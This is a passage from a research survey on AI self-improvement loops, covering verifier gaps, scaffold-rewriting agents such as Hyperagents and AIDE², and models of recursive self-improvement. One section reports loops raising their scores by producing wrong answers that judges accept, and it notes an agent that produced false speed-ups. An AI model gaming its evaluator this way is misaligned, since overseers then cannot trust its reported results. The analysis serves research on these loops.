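| 1.8B | 32.81% | 0.95 | 3.1% | 1.04 |
| 4B | 50.21% | 2.14 | 6.9% | 1.09 |
| 7B | 53.17% | 1.84 | 5.5% | 1.08 |
| 14B | 63.87% | 1.69 | 8.0% | 1.08 |
| 32B | 70.25% | 1.84 | 8.4% | 1.09 |
| 72B | 74.55% | 2.47 | 15.0% | 1.14 |

The relative gap more than doubles between the 4B and the 72B model, but the factor for the odds rises only from 1.09 to 1.14, and nearly all of that increase comes with the last model. Judgement seems to improve with size, but much less than the relative gap suggests. The gains are also small, at most 2.5 points with this method.

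Song and colleagues better separated the effect of judging ability from that of headroom by testing each generator with each verifier for the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. Fixing the generator also fixes the starting accuracy, so a larger gap must come from better judging. The gap grew with the verifier's capability, which is stronger evidence than the trend in the relative gap that larger models judge better.

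With the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable. The researchers attribute this to a stronger generator's mistakes being harder to detect. Having less room to improve could produce the same result for accurate models, but probably not for Llama-2, whose accuracy on GSM8K runs from 12% to 48%. In that range, the gap would grow with a judge as good as the one in the example. So as a model becomes more capable, it judges better but its mistakes become harder to detect, and the two effects partly cancel out when it judges its own work.

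### Newer models that already check their work

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, puzzles and factual questions. They calculated "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. This is the gap in points from the worked example. When models judged their own answers, more accurate models did not gain more. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing.

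Such models may already have checked their answers. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can detect, a second check will find few more. The phrases are only a rough sign of real checking, since a model can write "wait" and then continue with the same mistake.

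Post-training for reasoning had a similar effect within a model family. It raised Qwen3's average accuracy by 35.4%, but the models then accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-judgement. They became better at judging answers from other families. Verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled their own. A loop with a strong reasoning model may therefore gain more from using a judge from another family than from having the model judge its own answers.

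Lu and colleagues note an apparent conflict with the earlier scaling result and attribute it to that study's use of older models. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because *Mind the Gap* also found no trend when the gap was measured in points, only in the relative gap. Even that trend disappeared when Song and colleagues tested the post-trained versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It held for Llama-2's chat models, but there were only three of them.

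### Training on self-judged answers and on true answers

How much self-judgement reduces the gain is easiest to see when the same loop also runs with the correct answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, on a logic puzzle in which the model has to work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. These loops change the model's weights by training it to prefer answers that the judge accepted over those it rejected, so they are only indirect evidence about scaffold edits.

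In the simplest version, the model judges each answer several times, and the loop discards answers with no clear verdict. In another version, the model also revises rejected answers using its own feedback.

| Model | Start | Self-judged | Self-judged with revision | Judged with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
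| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With revision, the 1B model achieved none of the gain possible with true answers, the 4B model achieved 72% and the 12B model 87%. This share is a better measure of the judge than the gain in points, because it accounts for how much the loop could gain with a perfect judge. The 4B model gained about twice as many points as the 12B model, despite its smaller share.

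Without revision, the share was 62% for the 4B model and 59% for the 12B model. The 12B model's advantage may therefore come more from using feedback than from telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures without revision are slightly inflated because they are the best results from four settings for how clear a verdict had to be. The 1B model got worse in the other three settings.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before self-judgement helps. But none of the three Gemma models they trained on the puzzles started with an accuracy between 7.8% and 31.0%, so a gradual rise would fit the results as well as a threshold does. They also found smaller gains on open-ended problems. After training on its own judgements of a broad set of reasoning questions, the 4B model gained only 1.6 points on a set of 500 MATH problems.

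Repeating the loop didn't make up for the weaker judge. After one self-judged round, a second self-judged round raised the 4B model to at most 43.3%, while a second round with true answers raised it to 53.2%, so the model could evidently still learn more from these puzzles.

Song and colleagues saw the gap itself disappear when they retrained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers. On GSM8K it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. More capable models therefore didn't get more rounds out of the loop. The 7B model also came to solve fewer questions at least once in many attempts, probably because it had settled on wrong answers that its judge accepted. This loss did not occur when true answers did the filtering, but it did occur with the 72B model as the judge. (Loops that change only the scaffold can level off for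 other reasons.)

### Recognising facts and recalling them

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but this depends on the task. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gains close to zero at every model size they tested. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against. A model also needs enough reasoning ability to carry out the check, even an easy one. On small Sudoku puzzles, where a correct grid is easy to check in principle, most models gained nothing, but Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8% to 25.8%.

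*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found a large gap between models' ability to recognise facts and their ability to produce them. Open models trained on invented facts learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. It gave the right final score for basketball games from around 2013 only 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

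That figure is probably much too high for a self-improvement loop. The researchers supplied the false scores, but a loop has to catch the model's own mistakes, and a model that recalls a score incorrectly is likely to judge that score correct. This may explain much of the disagreement with the trivia results, since those experiments filtered the model's own answers.

For facts, a large gap is also a poor indicator of capability. Davidson and colleagues found that the gap opens when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it and closes when the model has seen the fact often enough to recall it. Smaller versions of the frontier models had larger gaps than the full versions. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change overall accuracy on either task.

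GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting near misses (songs that had held a chart position in a neighbouring week) than at rejecting random songs from the top ten. The late rounds of a loop may pose a similar problem, because the versions to compare are often nearly the same.

### A theory of why the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe retraining with two quantities. U_s is the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects after judging several. Lower values are better. The difference G = U_s − U_v drives the improvement of both:

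dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

The constants α and β are the rates at which the ordinary and the selected answers improve, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives both. Because α is larger than β, the ordinary answers catch up with the selected ones. The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and the improvement stops there. The final uncertainty is

U_s(end) = U_s(start) − α[G(start) − b/k] / (α − β)

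If two models give equally good ordinary answers and have the same constants, the one that judges its output better therefore ends up performing better. Exponential curves fitted the measurements well for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its accuracy on the MATH questions it trained on rose from 30.3% to 45.1% during training.

However, a smooth levelling-off is easy to fit, and lower uncertainty does not necessarily mean less error, since a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. The theory also predicts that if two models select equally good answers at the start, the one with worse ordinary answers, and therefore the larger gap, will finish with lower uncertainty. That is hard to believe as a general rule. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, and the equations are safer for describing a training run than for predicting which model will gain more.

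One of their comparisons does agree with the results for reasoning models. Among three versions of a 1B model, the one with the least training had the largest gap and improved fastest, while the fully post-trained version had little left to gain.

### Higher scores without better work

A stronger model can raise its score by finding wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, or 60% of all answers. If the model learns to make its mistakes more convincing, so that the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the overall acceptance rate rises to 72%. A loop that uses this rate as its score records a gain of 12 points, although no answer has improved. The accepted answers have become less reliable, with 67% correct instead of 80%.

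This doesn't require an intention to deceive, because selection alone favours whatever the judge overrates. In the knockout tournaments in *Mind the Gap*, each round generally added less accuracy than the one before. Song and colleagues explain that answers that reach later rounds are more likely to exploit the verifier's errors. The verifiers also tended to score too high, and the most common score for every model the researchers examined was 10 out of 10.

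Even a score based on known correct answers can overstate the improvement. After one round of retraining, two Qwen-1.5 models scored higher than the filtered answers they had learned from. The extra gain came from formatting answers as the marking software required. The faulty scoring function in the Self-Taught Optimizer also inflated scores, even though it ran real code.

This problem grows with capability if proposers get better at producing convincing mistakes faster than judges get better at catching them. The tests of each generator with each verifier show both tendencies. Lu and colleagues provide the closest measurement for a model that judges itself, finding that more accurate models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. But those models were only trying to answer questions, and a loop that rewards acceptance over many rounds could make the problem worse.

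A direct test would run proposers of different strengths against the same judge and also score every accepted version on hidden tests. If the judge's scores exceeded the hidden-test scores by a wider margin with stronger proposers, the loop's own measurements would be getting less reliable as capability increased. Each comparison would need new hidden tasks, because a loop that learns which versions passed can adapt to a fixed set without seeing the questions.

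## Whether gains continue over many rounds

A stronger base model could keep a loop's score rising for longer without making the loop compound, which would require the improver itself to improve. There is much more evidence about rising scores than about compounding, because almost every loop experiment records scores but few test whether the improver has gotten better.

### Why the gains have to shrink

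Suppose a quality score can't exceed a ceiling B. If the score starts at V_0 and round t raises it by η_t, then all the gains together can't exceed the distance from the start to the ceiling:

η_1 + η_2 + η_3 + … ≤ B − V_0

A loop that starts at 0.5 and has a ceiling of 0.8 can gain at most 0.3. At 0.03 per round, it would reach the ceiling in ten rounds, so a loop that never stops improving must make smaller and smaller gains.

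Gains can grow for several rounds before the bound forces them to shrink. Gains of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15 also add up to 0.3, and a researcher who stopped after the fourth round would have seen the gain double every time.

A stronger base model may raise the highest score a self-improvement loop can reach or help the loop approach it faster. In the hypothetical loops below, every score starts at 0.5, and each round closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to the loop's highest reachable score.

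| Loop | Ceiling | Share closed per round | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 4 | Total possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.80 | 20% | 0.060 | 0.031 | 0.30 |
| Stronger model, faster pace | 0.80 | 40% | 0.120 | 0.026 | 0.30 |
| Stronger model, higher ceiling | 0.95 | 20% | 0.090 | 0.046 | 0.45 |

The stronger models do better, but their gains are not self-sustaining, since all three loops level off. From round 4 onwards, the stronger model's faster loop gains less than the weak model's loop, although its score is higher throughout. Comparing only late gains would make the stronger model look worse.

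Lu's search for small logic programs separates the effect on search speed from the effect on which tasks can be solved. Counterexamples made the search faster without changing which tasks it could solve. Allowing it to edit every operation in the program, instead of only those in the bottom layer, raised the number of solvable tasks from 81 to 2,187. It also raised the average number of checks with counterexamples from 5.6 to 10.4. Lu proved that no search strategy could have solved at least one of the new tasks under the old restriction. Similarly, a new tool may increase the number of tasks a scaffold can solve, while better advice on using the existing tools may only speed up the search.

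### The stationarity dichotomy

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and two colleagues at the software company OnCorps use the bound to study whether a coding agent with frozen weights must level off. Their "stationarity dichotomy" describes two cases. If the best result the agent's edits can reach stays fixed, the gains shrink to zero. If the set of reachable edits keeps growing fast enough to sustain some minimum gain every round, quality grows without limit.

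Applying this to a frozen model involves two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable edits while the weights stay the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check patches that it couldn't check before. The second is that each model, with weights W, has an ultimate ceiling, V*(W), which no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

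Under these assumptions, a frozen model's performance eventually levels off, but its gains needn't shrink steadily before then, because a scaffold change can make new improvements possible. Only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise the ceiling, V*(W). If stronger models have higher ceilings, their loops can gain more from the same starting score, but they still level off.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state that they have proved neither assumption. Unlimited growth also can't occur on an ordinary benchmark, because the share of tasks solved can't exceed 100%. Even a gain of one point per round can last at most 100 rounds. A flat benchmark curve may mean that the agent can't find more improvements or that it has no tasks left to solve.

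They also claim the theory predicts Xue and Yang's result, in which the free-form loop beat the fixed pipeline with a strong proposer but lost with a weaker one. A ceiling doesn't explain that loss, because extra freedom can't lower the best score reachable in principle. The weaker proposer must have failed to find the good edits or to keep them.

Records of real programming work are consistent with gains levelling off, but they don't show why. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted development, each commit changed about 0.77 times as much code as the one before. The figure was 0.86 for human programmers in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. People often make the large changes first and polish afterwards, which would produce this pattern even without a fixed limit on what they could change.

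The stronger model made no visible difference in these sessions. Net lines added came to about 55% of all lines added or deleted with both Claude Opus and the less capable Claude Sonnet. But developers chose the model themselves and often used Opus to plan and Sonnet to carry out the plan, so the two did different work. The measure also doesn't show whether the code ran correctly.

The researchers propose a better experiment but did not run it. It would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Each scaffold would attempt the same tasks in every round, including those it had already solved. If scaffolds can extend what a frozen model can do, the richer ones should solve more tasks given many attempts, and only the tool-writing scaffold could raise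 its own plateau during a run. Testing this theory would take only one model, but finding out whether stronger models level off later would require several.

### Sonnet and Haiku over four rounds

The same researchers tested a simpler loop in 1,650 runs with Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent had four rounds to repair a bug and could revise its patch but not its scaffold. The 55 bugs came from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software-repair tasks, and each model attempted each bug five times with each of three kinds of feedback between rounds. When the researchers checked their scoring software on patches known to be correct, it rejected 23 of the first 50. They fixed two causes and rebuilt the task set, which probably made it easier than the full benchmark.

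The two models' average gains were about equal by the last round, but solved tasks count as zeros in that average, and Sonnet had solved more of them. Sonnet stays well ahead when only unfinished runs count:

| | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished runs, second round → fourth round | 113 → 49 | 194 → 158 |
| Share that improved in rounds 2, 3 and 4 | 42%, 36%, 22% | 16%, 7%, 9% |
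| Approximate gain per unfinished run, second → fourth round | 0.38 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.06 |

The last row divides the average gain by the share of runs that were still unfinished. By this estimate, Sonnet gained nearly three times as much as Haiku in both rounds, even though its remaining bugs were probably harder. Both models' gains fell by a little under 60% between the two rounds. The stronger model therefore gained more over these few rounds, but its gains didn't shrink more slowly. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

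The type of feedback had no detectable effect, but the test was so small that it had only an 11% chance of detecting one.

### Longer runs on engineering tasks

Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier-Eng*, followed searches much longer than four rounds on 47 engineering tasks. In one task, the model writes a program that charges a lithium battery as fast as possible without overheating or damaging it, and a simulator scores each version. These loops improve a design without changing the agent, so they show only whether a score keeps rising.

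The researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the open model gpt-oss-120b under three search methods. ABMCTS explores a tree of candidate programs, while OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve use evolutionary search. The figures are medians over the tasks.

| Search method | Model | Gain over the start | Share of gain in first quarter of run | Point in run of last improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMCTS | Opus 4.6 | 61.6% | 0.89 | 53% |
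| ABMCTS | gpt-oss-120b | 50.4% | 0.99 | 30% |
| OpenEvolve | Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 0.97 | 70% |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 58.9% | 0.99 | 53% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Opus 4.6 | 72.9% | 0.95 | 44% |
| ShinkaEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 68.3% | 0.89 | 64% |

Opus, the stronger model, gained more in total than gpt-oss-120b with every search method, but whether it also kept improving for longer depended on the method. With ABMCTS, Opus made 11% of its improvement after the first quarter of the run, compared with only 1% for gpt-oss-120b. The difference almost disappeared with OpenEvolve and reversed with ShinkaEvolve, where gpt-oss-120b made a larger share of its gain late and found its last improvement later.

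Differences of this size may also disappear when the experiment is repeated. In a separate comparison of nine models, Chi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again under the same protocol, and its average rank improved from 5.68, in the lower part of the table, to 3.54, the best of all.

In a test of how gains decline over a long run, gpt-oss-120b worked on every task for 500 rounds with OpenEvolve. The chance of an improvement in round t fell roughly as 1/t, and the size of the k-th improvement fell roughly as 1/k. Under the 1/t rule, a loop finds about as many improvements between rounds 200 and 400 as between rounds 100 and 200. The median task had seven improvements in 500 rounds.

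Under these two rules, total gains have no upper limit, but progress nearly stops. If the improvements have relative sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first seven add up to 2.59. Reaching twice that total takes 100 improvements, which would need about 10^42 rounds at the observed rate. The real data follow the rules only approximately, and the experiment used only the weaker of the two models. Repeating the measurements with Opus would show whether a stronger model's gains decline more slowly.

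Later rounds were still useful. On ten of the tasks, with a total of 256 steps, one continuous search scored highest. The best of 16 separate 16-step searches reached only 91% of its score. A long search builds on its earlier results, although it improves more and more slowly.

### A proposer that can rewrite itself

Testing whether the improver itself gets better requires a different experiment, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most direct. Its system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents take their instructions for self-modification from a fixed procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine can become a better improver because its test tasks and its self-modification both consist of programming. Getting better at a task such as writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting its code.

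A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes, which can edit the whole program, including itself. The system keeps the archive of earlier versions. The base models, tasks, evaluator and rule for picking parents from the archive stay fixed.

To test whether self-rewriting helps, Zhang and colleagues compared this system with one whose proposer stays at its first version. Each ran five times for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing the reward function used to train a simulated robot. These are the median scores on test tasks, on a scale where higher is better:

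| Task | Start | Proposer frozen at first version | Proposer can rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |

The starting score of zero on paper review exaggerates the difference. The first agent didn't produce answers in the required format, so it scored zero however good its judgement was. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. Much of the gain on this task came from learning to submit a valid answer, which the frozen proposer usually failed to do in 100 rounds.

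The researchers report p-values below 0.05 for the differences between the two systems. They used a signed-rank test, which can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of runs, so the test was presumably one-sided.

The first proposer was also deliberately simple. It received the location of the code and past results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify whatever it liked. Over the run, the proposers added features that many human-designed loops have from the start. One wrote a performance tracker that compared the average score of the last five versions with that of the five before. Another kept notes on past mistakes, such as a change to the paper reviewer that had made it accept 94% of papers.

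A proposer whose instructions people had adapted to these tasks scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. The hyperagents' medians were higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. On the programming benchmark Polyglot, the hyperagents gained 18.3 points and the original Darwin Gödel Machine gained 16.5. The experiment shows that a loop can turn a very basic proposer into a good one, but there is much less evidence that it can improve on a good one.

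### Moving the improved proposer to a new task

The strongest evidence for a better improver comes from a new task, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs and froze their proposers. They then measured the improvement each could produce within k new versions:

imp@k = test score of the best new version − test score of the starting version

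Validation tasks determined which version counted as the best. With k = 50 and five runs per condition, the results were:

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Proposer only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The worst run with a transferred proposer did far better than the best run with neither part. Since the proposer stayed frozen and had never worked on this task, it must have learned something general about making improvements. The first agent again scored zero for giving invalid answers, so the format problem affects this test too. Part of what transferred may be a tendency to find and repair such failures.

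To test whether gains in the ability to improve compound, Zhang and colleagues also let the transferred hyperagents keep rewriting themselves on the grading task for 200 rounds. They reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for hyperagents that started from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The frozen proposers had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds. With four times as many rounds and a proposer that could keep improving, the median was only 0.01 higher, or about one task in the 100-task test set.

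Earlier learning therefore sped up early progress but did not clearly raise the final score. There may have been little room to improve on the grading task, since a human-designed grader scored 0.670 on the same test set. But a hyperagent that started from that grader raised the grader's score on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The results also can't show whether gains compound more with stronger models, because outside programming, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed all the changes and each task had a fixed target model.

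### Judging an agent by its descendants

Most loops choose which version to build on by its score, but the highest-scoring version may not lead to the best successors. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system designed to address this problem, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues developed in 2025. It rates an agent by the combined performance of the versions that descend from it, a measure called "clade metaproductivity".

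Suppose agent A scores 50% and its descendants average 45%, while agent B scores 45% and its descendants average 53%. A search guided by the agents' own scores builds on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine tends to build on B. It draws a success rate for each agent's family at random from the range that is plausible given the results so far, then expands the family with the highest draw. A family with few results has a wide range, so it can be chosen even when another family has a better record.

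Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew the true clade metaproductivity could simulate a Gödel machine, which makes only changes it can prove are beneficial. A real search has to estimate this value from the descendants it has already tested.

The measure is useful for guiding a search, but it doesn't isolate the ability to improve. An agent C that scores 60% and whose descendants stay at 60% would look better than B, although its family has made no progress. Zhang and colleagues use a different measure when they choose which hyperagents to transfer. They subtract the ancestor's score from each descendant's and give less weight to later generations:

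G(i) = average over descendants j of (score of j − score of i) × 0.6^d

Here d is the number of generations between i and j. If B's line of descent scores 50%, 54% and 55%, its growth score is 2.8 points, while C's is zero. Even a high growth score doesn't prove that the ancestor caused the improvement, because a descendant's score may come from one lucky edit. The controlled test with a frozen proposer is better evidence.

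Judging a change by what happens after it is an old idea. Ren and colleagues mention the "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s, which undid a program's earlier changes to itself when necessary to keep its long-term rewards accelerating.

### AIDE²: an eight-day run by a company that sells research agents

In July 2026, the company Weco presented AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that does research tasks, such as building machine-learning models. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that the system ran without human help for eight days and found seven successive improvements. These included a new search strategy and better ways to compress and manage the agent's growing memory.

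The improved agents were then tested on four benchmarks that the loop had not used, including weather forecasting, which was quite unlike the tasks that guided the search. On all four, the best agent matched or beat a research agent that engineers had built by hand.

All five researchers work for Weco, which sells a research agent and, according to AI Engineer, raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025. The company has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent replication would be valuable. The held-out benchmarks make it less likely that the gains come only from fitting the tasks used for selection.

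*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese-language article on self-improving AI (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), describes the July report in more detail. Over 100 rounds, the loop rejected about 90% of the proposed changes. Every test had a fixed computing budget, so a new version couldn't win by using more. The agent also couldn't see the scores that decided which versions were kept, a precaution taken because an early version had produced many false speed-ups when optimizing code for graphics processors.

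Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. This is a weaker condition than compounding, because the agent that does the editing can stay the same from round to round.

Weco grades self-improvement by level. At Level 1, self-improvement is more cost-effective than human engineering. At Level 2, the improved agent is also a better improver, and at Level 3, progress keeps accelerating on a constant budget. Weco claims only Level 1, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. The company tested Level 2 by putting an improved agent in the outer role, as the improver. That agent found improvements faster but reached no higher final score.

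Hyperagents produced much the same result on the grading task. In both systems, improving the improver seems to have sped up gains without raising the limit they reached. The base model may set that limit, as the stationarity dichotomy assumes, but gains would also level off if the benchmark had little room left for improvement. Rerunning the test with a stronger model in the same scaffold would help separate these explanations.

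According to a blog post by Noqta, the published run used Claude Opus 4.7 as the outer agent and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash inside the inner agent. If so, a strong model improved the scaffold of a weaker one, and the result doesn't show how the loop would perform with other pairs of models.

### The missing comparison across base models

Neither Hyperagents nor the Darwin Gödel Machine tested compounding across a series of weaker and stronger base models, and the accounts of AIDE² mention no such test. The closest result is from SelfSearch, where freezing the improver reduced performance slightly more with a DeepSeek model than with a GPT model. The difference was only about one point and the models come from different developers, so this is almost no evidence about the effect of capability.

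It would be straightforward to run the Hyperagents comparison with four base models of increasing strength, each with a frozen and a self-rewriting proposer. The starting proposer should already handle formats, records and memory well, so that the loop can't gain just by adding them. The tasks should leave even the strongest model plenty of room to improve. If compounding gets stronger as base models improve, the self-rewriting proposer's lead over the frozen one would grow from the weakest model to the strongest.

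Cost may be one reason such a test is missing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 100-round run on their two main tasks uses about 84 million tokens. Testing both versions with four models, five times each, would take 40 such runs, or roughly 3.3 billion tokens.

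## The argument that these systems are early feedback loops that will scale

The idea that today's self-improvement loops are the weak beginnings of a much stronger process depends on four premises:

1. Loop gain rises with the capability of the base model.
2. A system that a loop has improved is also better at making the next improvement.
3. The gains help to build the next base model.
4. This help outpaces the growing difficulty of further progress.

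The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) and the later experiments with different proposers and targets support the first premise for some loops and tasks but not for others. Hyperagents and AIDE² address the second premise. Their improved improvers worked faster but did not clearly reach higher final scores. Loops that change only a scaffold can't test the third premise, because the base model stays the same. They can't test the fourth either, although their shrinking gains show that progress within a loop gets harder.

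### Why the first premise does not make a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, the output comes back as an input. A STOP run is a loop of this kind because each improver produces its successor. The argument for scaling rests on the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came from outside the loop, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 without using anything STOP produced. STOP had no way to change the model it ran on, so the experiment measured only how a better model changes the loop.

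The return fraction k measures the missing connection. Suppose people make one unit of progress on a base model, and each unit causes k further units because the better model helps to build its successor. The first unit then causes k units, those cause k × k, and so on:

total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is less than 1

| k | Total after four returns | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|
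| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 6.11 | no limit |

At k = 0.3, the feedback adds less than half a unit to the one unit people contributed. At k = 0.9 it adds nine units, and from k = 1 upwards progress continues without further outside help. Early results don't distinguish these cases well. After four returns, the total is 4.1 for k = 0.9 and 6.1 for k = 1.1, although the first process levels off at 10 and the second keeps speeding up forever.

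Loop gain can rise with capability while k stays at zero. Suppose three successive base models gain 2, 6 and 12 points from the same loop, but the company uses the improved scaffolds only to process insurance claims. The loop has become six times as strong while contributing nothing to the next model. k can also be above zero without any self-improvement loop, as when engineers use a model with a handwritten scaffold to write better training code.

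The first premise matters only in combination with the third. Suppose one unit of model progress adds 0.6 units of useful research work, and one unit of research work adds 0.5 units of model progress, so k is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If better scaffolds raise the 0.6 to 0.9, k rises to 0.45 and the total from one outside unit rises from 1.43 to 1.82. If the research is never used to train a new model, the 0.5 becomes zero, and k is zero however good the scaffolds are.

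### An economic version of the model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out a fuller version of this chain. They ask how much a one-unit increase in model capability raises the capability of the next generation. The connection runs through algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less training computation to reach a given level. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

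return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

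There is almost no direct evidence on that factor. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude quadrupled their output. Spreading that increase over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 gives about 9% per point, or 0.6 of the threshold. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the return per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the latest value.

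The 0.6 is not exactly comparable to the toy model's k. When k is below 1, the toy process eventually stops after the outside push ends. Below the economic threshold, progress continues, but its growth rate falls unless people keep adding researchers, computing power or other inputs.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration either. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, and reducing its resource use to zero cuts the total to 50. Overall efficiency can therefore double at most. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Scaffold loops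 also depend on easy checks, so they seem more likely to produce a growth spurt than steady acceleration.

### The case for a first stage

People who see scaffold loops as an early stage can point out that a proposer diagnoses failures and repairs code, which is also part of AI research. Engineers already use coding agents when developing new models, so a loop that improves a coding agent may improve a tool used to build the next model. This makes the third premise plausible but doesn't give a value for k.

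Zelikman and colleagues give a reason to expect the second premise to hold as well. An improver that is good at improving ordinary programs is more likely to be a well-built scaffold, and so more likely to be good at improving itself. They present this as an intuition behind STOP's design and say that it can fail.

*Recursa* (2026) presents a scaffold loop as a step towards a larger one. Its agents learn from their own attempts at tasks and revise a store of instructions, skills and memory, without a stronger model to write the revisions. Their performance on held-out tasks improved. The goal, described as ongoing work, is a system that also improves its base model and the rest of its harness. The paper says that learning depends on the capability of the underlying models but does not investigate how model limitations affect it, so it assumes something close to the first premise without testing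 it.

A comment on the forum post *superintelligent ai is possible in the 2020s* argues that a self-improvement loop may not need to be clever. Evolution and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training) are mindless and still produce enormous improvements. The commenter expected the strongest models of 2026 to be clearly capable of recursive improvement, through machine-learning research and scaffold development.

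Mindless search works when each trial takes few resources and the score is reliable, but scaffold loops often meet neither condition. A commenter in an older thread, *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, raised the problem of unreliable scores. If only one proposal in a thousand is a real improvement, most of the proposals that even a slightly unreliable evaluator accepts will be false improvements. A more capable proposer eases this problem by making good proposals less rare, so the first premise matters even if the loop itself is simple.

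Other writers base the argument on the automation of AI research rather than on scaffold experiments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI research will be automated from end to end. The Hyperdimensional newsletter's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, mostly through AI agents. Elon Musk has said that each xAI model is built by the one before it, with people less and less involved.

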